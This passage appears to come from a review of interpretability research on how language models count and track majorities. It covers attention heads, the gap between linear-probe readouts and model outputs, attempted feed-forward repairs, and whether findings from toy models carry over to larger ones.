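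| Model | Direct, 1,000 tokens | Written steps, 1,000 tokens | Direct, 20,000 tokens | Written steps, 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 36.7% | 100% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| Nemotron-3-4B | 46.7% | 96.7% | 13.3% | 73.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B (separate versions for each mode) | 73.3% | 96.7% | 16.7% | 70% |

For direct answers, certain heads spread their attention over most of the records at once. Switching off these heads in Qwen3-8B changed the count by an average of 54.5 per cent of the true number, compared with 4 per cent for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The model's internal states for neighbouring counts were also closer together at higher counts. This is expected from the limits on exact counting in small models, because each additional item changes an average less than the one before.

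With written steps, the heads attend to one record at a time as the model lists them. The model also keeps track of its progress when the list is unnumbered. In one experiment, the researchers copied the internal state from one list item into the item before it, for example from the sixth into the fifth. Qwen3-8B then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials, as if it had already listed the sixth. It never did so in the control trials. Listing can still fail on long texts because the model may miss a record at any step. If it has a 2 per cent chance of missing each record, it will list all the records in a text with twenty only 67 per cent of the time.

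Larger models also lose accuracy as the input grows. *Oolong* (2025) is a benchmark of questions that require combining information from across a long text. On its synthetic part, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.9 at 8,000 tokens to 62.4 at 128,000, and GPT-5 fell from 85.6 to 46.4. Both models date from 2025, so these are not the best scores now possible. The results table also doesn't separate direct answers from those reached with written steps or code. This matters because a model that can run code can solve noisy majority with a one-line program, without any counting mechanism of its own.

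### A correct count and a wrong answer

A model may answer wrongly even when its internal activations contain the correct count. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models how many items were in lists of 3 to 15. On one part of the test, Qwen 2.5 32B counted lists of ten correctly every time, but lists of eleven only 5 per cent of the time. It and several other models tended to give a nearby even number when the correct count was odd. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were instead nearly always too low.

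When the models were wrong, a linear probe still recovered the true count 85 to 96 per cent of the time. The good heads in noisy majority show the same gap between what a new classifier can recover and what the model outputs. Tokenisation doesn't explain the errors, since all seven models did better on lists of random strings than on lists of common words, even though the random strings used about four times as many tokens per item.

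The researchers then tried to repair the odd-number errors by reversing and halving the output of a late feed-forward layer. This corrected 20 to 25 per cent of them in two Qwen models but only 5.5 per cent in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. Even in Qwen, the change fixed 84 answers but broke 182.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) traces a similar failure to a feed-forward layer near the end of the model. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 when asked to count ten repetitions of "apple". A probe can recover the count from nearly every layer, but the late feed-forward layer pushes the output to 8, and switching it off changes the answer.

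The probe may be reading the length of the list, though, rather than the number of apples. In the lists used to fit it, every item was the same word, so the two were always equal. When one of the ten items was "banana", all five models in the study gave the wrong number of apples, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10. Venkatesh interprets this as a failure to notice the banana, but a model that reported the length of the list would also answer 10. Lists with varying numbers of irrelevant words would separate the two explanations, just as the 2s in noisy majority separate the majority from the length of the string.

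### Do toy models help or mislead?

The bracket circuit is the best evidence that toy results help. Gao and colleagues worked out a mechanism in a model built to be easy to read, used it to predict an unusual error, and found the error in ordinary models too. In a second case, Shan and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers from scratch to count letters in shuffled passages of Shakespeare. The one that listed the letters first reached 95 per cent accuracy, and the one that answered directly reached 21 per cent. The two developed the same contrasting attention patterns as the large models. But the researchers had already seen these patterns in large models, so the toy experiment confirmed an existing hypothesis.

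There is also direct evidence that the findings may not carry over. Nikankin and colleagues question whether algorithms from networks trained only on arithmetic extend to general language models, and their own results suggest a less unified mechanism. The Anthropic team made little progress when they began by testing for quantities they expected Haiku to represent. They had been looking for a combination of position and line width, but the model represents the two separately. They discovered this only after using a method that extracts features without specifying them in advance. They recommend studying tasks that are common in a model's training text over tasks that interest theorists. The failed repair in Gemma shows that a result may not transfer even between two large models that make the same mistake.

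These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of a toy result. Toy work has succeeded at least once as a source of predictions to test in a named larger model, but it has a poor record as a description of what the larger model does. The dispute over the Clock shows how easily researchers can apply a name more widely than the evidence supports.

The available evidence suggests that the findings on majority do not carry over directly. A head that computes the share of one letter would weight every position equally and do as well with 60 letters as with 20, provided the share stays the same. Xue and colleagues held the share constant, and direct answers still got worse with length and favoured the latest letters. The conversational format may have contributed, since it puts other text between the letters. But the noisy majority models could not have shown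 a preference for recent letters, because they have no information about position.
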